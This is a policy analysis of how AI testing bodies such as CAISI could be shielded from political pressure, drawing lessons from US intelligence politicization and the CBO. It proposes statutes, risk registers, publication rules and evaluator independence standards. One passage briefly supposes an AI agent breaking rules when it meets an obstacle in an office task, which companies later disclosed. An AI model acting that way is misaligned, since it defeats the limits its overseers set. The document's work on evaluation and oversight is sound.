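Intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government also slowed during Trump's second term and sometimes stopped temporarily, according to eight current and former officials and other people briefed on the matter (Banco and Landay, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, 2026). *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Republican-run Congress had given the agencies little scrutiny and that House Democrats planned to investigate firings, cuts and self-censorship. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

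*Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (2025) observes that both parties now believe intelligence is politicized, but they blame different people. A Democratic inquiry that looked only at pressure from Trump's appointees would repeat the mistake of the readers who used only one half of Zulauf's report.

None of these rules makes a president heed a warning, either. Curlee (2026) writes in *After Good Faith* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Trump that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, and that the administration underestimated the danger before the 2026 war.

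### Which protections worked

The table compares the protections in the two disputes and shows whose cooperation each one needs.

| Protection | Election threats, 2020 | Venezuelan gang, 2025 | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standards | Gave the ombudsman a basis for his findings; didn't prevent the delays | May have helped analysts keep their conclusion | Managers, and the director, who can rewrite them |
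| Alternative analysis and dissent | Put a minority view on record despite pressure | FBI disagreement appeared in a separate report | Managers who allow dissent |
| Review of finished reports | Found no problem | No published result | The director's staff |
| Ombudsman | Recorded pressure from both directions, after the election | No published inquiry | The director, who appoints the ombudsman |
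| Congress | Senate committee requested an inquiry | Little scrutiny before the 2026 election | The majority party, and officials who share information |
| Public records and the press | Public could read the unclassified report | Revealed the memo and Kent's emails | Officials who release records, and people willing to leak |

The ombudsman has the best record of finding a problem. Zulauf criticized the CIA's managers, the analysts and his own director, Ratcliffe, in a report that the public could read. That took some courage and a director who let him finish. Ratcliffe agreed with much of the half of the report on China, which may have made the rest easier for him to accept. An ombudsman whose findings all criticized the director would be in a weaker position.

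The Venezuela memo is the only good candidate for a case where the rules prevented a problem. An official asked for a rewrite to protect his superiors, and the analysts kept their main judgment. Directive 203 gave them written grounds for refusing, but they might have refused without it. CIA analysts resisted strong pressure to link Iraq with al-Qaeda in 2002, two years before Congress passed the law.

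The rules did not visibly protect the council's two leaders, which may matter more in the long run than the survival of one memo. The next council's members know what happened to the last council, and they have to decide how to write about a subject on which the president has already taken a position. If they soften a draft before anyone asks them to, there will be no email like Kent's for a newspaper to publish.

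The new Congress could find an early sign of such self-censorship in the yearly count of complaints to the ombudsmen, although a low count might mean that analysts have stopped complaining. The report due on February 1, 2027, will be the last one unless Congress extends the requirement.

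## Ways to protect a testing agenda from political pressure

Written rules helped American intelligence analysts stand by their assessment of a Venezuelan gang in 2025, although two of their leaders lost their jobs. AI testers have fewer rules to appeal to. CAISI, the American testing center, manages agreements with AI companies and tests foreign models, but no statute gives it these duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials can therefore change most of its work without asking Congress.

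### A mandate in law

A statute would list the tasks a testing body must do, and only the legislature could remove them. Peter Kyle dropped bias from the British institute's work without a new law. Under such a statute, he would have needed Parliament's approval. His party's large majority would probably have given it, but he would have had to defend the choice in a debate.

Members of Congress have proposed several such statutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* notes that both chambers have had bipartisan bills to authorize the center. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would authorize $100 million a year for the center, ten times its current allocation, and move it out of NIST, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The commerce secretary would appoint its director (Office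 of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Authorization alone would not fund the center, because Congress would still have to vote on the sum each year.

In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare her version with two newer proposals:

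| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval, which a model would need before release | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

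All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mainly want to restrain AI companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement promises due process but doesn't mention protecting testers from the officials above them. That omission matters because the act would let the commerce secretary block a model's release, and officials have more reason to pressure testers when a test result can legally stop a product. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut off two models without publishing a test that justified it.

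A statute can also lock in a bad list of risks to test. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The EU's legal definition of systemic risk gave drafters a reason to leave discrimination off the compulsory list. Legislators would do better to write a broad duty to test for serious harm and keep the detailed list somewhere easier to amend. A statute covering only CAISI wouldn't have changed the 2026 hacking benchmark, because Trump gave that job to the NSA.

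### A public register of risks

The detailed list could go in a public register. Each entry would define one risk, give the reason for testing it, and record which models the body had tested for it, when, and with how many attempts. An official who wanted to add or remove an entry would have to publish reasons and allow perhaps 60 days for comments.

This would have had the most effect in the spring of 2025. The American institute would have had to define "ideological bias" and explain why it was dropping "AI fairness", and Kyle would have had to give fuller reasons for dropping bias.

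The register should also list risks that nobody is testing. An entry such as "not tested since March" would keep readers from mistaking an untested risk for a clean result. It would also show when officials have kept a risk on the list but stopped funding tests for it.

A register can't make officials choose well. The European drafters explained why they made discrimination an optional risk to assess, and they kept that decision despite detailed criticism. That is tolerable if elected officials are entitled to set priorities. A register would also be of little use if it left out the most important tests, such as those under the secret framework described in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

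### A reserve for risks nobody listed

A testing body could also set aside part of its effort, say a tenth, for risks outside the register. This can take little away from the listed risks, because the first few attempts in an area raise the chance of finding a flaw far more than the last few. In the earlier example of a flaw that appears in 1 of every 200 attempts, moving 60 of a team's 600 attempts to an unlisted area lowers its chance of finding the flaw in the listed area from 95% to 93%. Its chance of finding an equally common flaw in the new area rises from zero to 26%.

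The reserve is still small. If the team spreads the 60 attempts over six unlisted areas and only one area has a flaw, it has about a 5% chance of finding that flaw. It would need to treat any odd result as a reason to investigate further, and then ask to add the risk to the register.

The testers who decide how to use the reserve have political preferences too, so they could let outsiders nominate subjects and draw some of them by lot. The EU's code already requires some open-ended testing. In the United States, such testing would have helped most in 2026, when the new benchmark covered only hacking. A tester with a free week might have given an agent an ordinary office task, put an obstacle in its way, and found the kind of rule-breaking that companies later disclosed.

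### The same tests for every country's models

CAISI usually gave Chinese and American models the same questions, but it published reports mainly about the Chinese ones. An even-handed rule would therefore have to cover both testing and publication. The center would run the same tests on every model above a set level of capability or use, and publish the same kind of report on each, identifying the model by name.

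Under this rule, Americans would have learned which of their own models were easiest to jailbreak. The center would have had to either name the American models that beat Kimi K3 at simulated attacks or withhold Kimi's name too. It should also compare a downloadable Chinese model with a downloadable American one before comparing the Chinese model with a filtered commercial service.

Companies lend CAISSI unreleased models voluntarily, and some would stop if it published unflattering reports about them. The center could avoid depending on their consent by testing the released version through the same paid service that customers use. This would reveal less than testing a special copy without safeguards, but it would show what the public is exposed to.

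### Methods fixed before the results

Testers can also commit in advance to their questions, scoring rules and comparison models. CAISI committed in advance to its list of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it had published a rule for choosing comparison models before its first DeepSeek report, readers could have been more confident that it hadn't picked GPT-5 mini for the cost comparison after seeing the prices.

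A tester can do this even if the test plan is secret. The tester runs the plan through a standard program that turns any file into a short code, then publishes the code and keeps the plan private. Changing one character of the plan would change the code, so a congressional committee or court that later sees the plan can recompute the code and confirm that nobody altered the plan after the results came in. The NSA could do this with its classified benchmark and its threshold for a "covered" model, and GSA could do it with its secret tests for ideological content.

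Red-teamers improvise, so they can't plan every test in advance. They should be free to follow up on a surprising answer, as long as they report planned and improvised tests separately. Setting the method in advance also doesn't correct a loaded question. Team B had written ground rules before it started in 1976, but officials had asked it only whether the Soviet threat was worse than the CIA thought.

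### Recorded dissent and an ombudsman

American intelligence agencies have to tell readers about significant disagreements, and their analysts can complain to an ombudsman. AI testers could use both safeguards. Unlike intelligence analysts, they can also often settle a dispute by running another test. A dissenting tester could therefore name the experiment that would show who is right, and the testing body could be required to run it or explain why not.

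An ombudsman for AI testing would do the most good by keeping a log of outside contacts. Staff would record who made each request to delay, change or drop a test, and when, including requests made through the informal White House reporting line described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In the Arlington case, a NIST employee who disagreed with withholding the red-team report could have asked the ombudsman to find out who decided and why.

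The intelligence agencies let the director appoint the ombudsman, but an AI testing body should not. An inspector general or a congressional committee could make the appointment instead. The ombudsman would also need to finish each inquiry within weeks, because a developer may replace a model before a longer inquiry ends.

### Publication by default

Under a rule of publication by default, secrecy would need a justification each time:

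1. The body publishes every evaluation within a set period, such as 90 days, unless a named official signs a reason for withholding it.
2. The official may remove only details that would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak, a software flaw nobody has fixed, or questions about making a weapon.
3. A withheld report still leaves a public entry with the model, the date, the subject, the number of attempts and the type of reason.
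4. Someone outside the administration, such as congressional staff with security clearances, checks the removals.
5. The secrecy expires after a year unless an official renews it.

Some findings do help attackers, which is why the second rule exists. Nobody needs to read the anthrax instructions that Britain's institute got from a chatbot. But few results are that dangerous. A hospital's security staff can learn something useful from Kimi K3's average score in a simulated attack, while an attacker would learn very little. The hard cases are rankings of the most capable models, which could help thieves choose which one to steal. Delaying publication until the company has improved its security would deal with many of those cases.

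This would have changed more of the earlier cases than any other protection. The Arlington report would have come out with a few techniques removed. CAISI's reported pause in publishing in June 2026 would have required a signed reason for each report. The 35 or more unpublished American evaluations would each have a public entry, so outsiders could at least see which risks the center was testing.

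While access remains voluntary, the strongest argument against the rule is that companies might respond by withholding their models. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, posted by ARI (2026), a coalition of civil society groups argued that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Compulsory access would remove the threat of companies withholding models, but it would also increase the government's power over them, so it should be introduced together with the other protections.

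### Several evaluators with separate funding

If one body ignores a risk, another may test it. Suppose three evaluators each have a 50% chance of skipping a subject. All three will skip it about 13% of the time if they decide independently, but 50% of the time if they all follow the same funder's wishes. Having more organizations doesn't guarantee independent decisions. The British institute, the American institute and the EU's drafters had separate budgets, but all three gave discrimination a lower priority in early 2025.

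Private evaluators could add variety to testing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills also rely on private testers. But a tester that depends on fees from AI companies faces commercial pressure instead of political pressure.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, tried to deal with this in a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. A company may not have organizational or financial control over the people evaluating it, and evaluators have to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves many ties to industry in place:

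- Its checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time. It doesn't ask about jobs they recently left or are about to take. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
- It bars control by the company under test but not by a competitor. Anthropic invested in the evaluation company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but the standard would allow the arrangement. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
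- It can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will end its access to the next model.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman's best example is an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluator METR shortly before the company went public. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". That answer was accurate because the question was too narrow to cover job talks. METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's report.

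He goes too far when he calls these evaluations "clearly captured". Ties to industry are a reason for suspicion, but capture would show up as a pattern of softened findings, and METR was hard on OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. His remedies are mostly easy to adopt, though. For years, medical journals have asked about recent employment, and AI evaluators could copy their rules.

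The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a company couldn't shop for a lenient one or deny future work to one that annoyed it. The idea resembles the oversight of financial auditors, which NTIA's *Financial Assurance* calls "relatively effective". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit, with entry requirements such as a record in red-teaming.

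A federal clearinghouse would also give politicians a new place to apply pressure, because whoever controls accreditation decides who may test. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much research on AI risk. An administration that shared this view could refuse to accredit those evaluators, so the clearinghouse would need published criteria and a right of appeal. Because companies would opt in to the fees, those with the most to hide could stay out.

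Private testing may not be worth the trouble while there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that there are about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. That independence would be from the companies, not from the president. A government body that tests every frontier model, plus a few outside evaluators whom neither the government nor the companies select, would protect against both corporate and presidential influence better than either group of testers alone.

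### Protected terms for directors

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The traditional American remedy is to give officials a fixed term and allow their removal only for misconduct or neglect. On June 29, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made that remedy much harder to use.

Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because keeping them didn't fit his priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices held, by six votes to three, that this limit was unconstitutional. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent commissions from removal.

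Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. The democratic objection to insulating AI testers is similar, since experts whom nobody can fire may pursue their own priorities. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

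Whether Congress can still protect the head of an AI testing body from being fired depends on what the body does. The Supreme Court treats carrying out a law against private parties as executive power, so the president could almost certainly fire at will a director who licensed or blocked models. The justices didn't decide the status of offices without executive power, and they cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A director who only tested and reported would have a better argument for protection.

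Congress may have another way to limit removals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling didn't directly address "inferior officers", who work under a department head. The Court had twice let Congress limit the removal of some of them. A testing director appointed by the commerce secretary might qualify for similar protection, but the new ruling may have weakened those precedents too. Congress would be wise not to rely on either approach until a court has tested it.

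The more power a testing body has to stop a dangerous model, the less Congress can protect its head from political pressure. Lawmakers could have one body test models and publish the results, and another decide what to do about them. The SAFE AI Act would separate these jobs only partly, because the evaluators and the secretary who could block a model would belong to the same department.

In 2026, a protected term might have forced the White House to give a reason for replacing Collin Burns, but it would not have kept Chris Fall, who resigned. It also would not stop a president from choosing a loyalist, who would then be hard for the next president to remove.

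The Congressional Research Service lists other tools Congress can use: Senate confirmation, minimum attendance rules and votes that need more than a simple majority. A testing body with a board from both parties could need a supermajority to drop a risk or withhold a report. The Service warns that these rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. If the board has to agree to keep a report secret, the report comes out when the board deadlocks, but if it has to agree to publish, a president could block every report by leaving seats empty.

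### What each protection covers

The table rates how well each protection works at each of the six points where officials can steer a test. "Strong" means it would usually stop or expose the steering, "some" means it would help in certain cases, and a dash means it would do little. The ratings are judgments based on the earlier cases.

| Protection | Mandate | Money and staff | List of risks | Choice of models | Design and scoring | Publication |
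|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in law | Strong | Some | Some | Some | – | Some |
| Public register with reasons | – | Some | Strong | Some | – | Some |
| Reserve for unlisted risks | – | Some | Some | – | – | – |
| Same tests for every country | – | – | – | Strong | Some | Some |
| Methods fixed in advance | – | – | – | Some | Strong | – |
| Dissent and ombudsman | – | – | Some | Some | Some | Some |
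| Publication by default | – | – | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
| Protected terms | – | Some | – | – | – | Some |
| Several evaluators | – | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |

Nothing in the table strongly protects funding or staff. OpenAI has proposed that the American center evaluate every frontier model before release, but developers could release their models once a deadline passed. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the center's capacity. An administration could defeat it by leaving posts vacant until the deadlines pass. Fees that Congress required companies to pay would help, because officials couldn't cut them as quietly as a budget line and companies couldn't withdraw them after a bad result.

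### The Congressional Budget Office as a check

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has worked under several of these rules for half a century. Congress created the office in 1974 to estimate what laws would cost, because it didn't trust the president's figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by vote. The office belongs to Congress and can't order anyone to do anything, so *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't threaten it. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may still set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions".

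The Congressional Budget Office has often disappointed the people who appointed its director. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress, it found that President Bill Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its early years, though the White House had promised a reduction. In 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress, it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 23 million more people without insurance after ten years.

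Its protected term probably explains only part of this. The office also has little control over which questions it answers. By law it estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, whichever party wrote it, and it publishes the results. A director couldn't please the majority by skipping an embarrassing bill. An AI testing body could have a similar duty, such as testing every model above a set capability for every risk in the register. This would have prevented the choice to report on Chinese models and not American ones, even under a director whom the president could fire.

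Politicians have still found ways to steer the CBO's figures. In 2025, Senate Republicans had it measure their tax bill against a baseline in which expiring tax cuts continued, so that extending the cuts appeared to cost nothing. The office also published an estimate by its usual method, which showed more than $3 trillion in added deficits over ten years, so the public could see both results. A testing body facing a dispute over how to define political bias could likewise publish its scores under both definitions.

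Congressional leaders can also ignore the CBO. The House passed its 2017 health bill almost three weeks before the CBO finished its estimate of the final version. The estimate then became a standard argument against the bill, which failed in the Senate. An AI testing body inside Congress would face the same risk. Its job would also be harder, because the CBO can estimate a bill's cost from public text and government data, while AI testers need access to a company's model. Congress could require companies to provide that access and have an executive agency enforce the requirement, but a hostile president could tell the agency not to enforce it.
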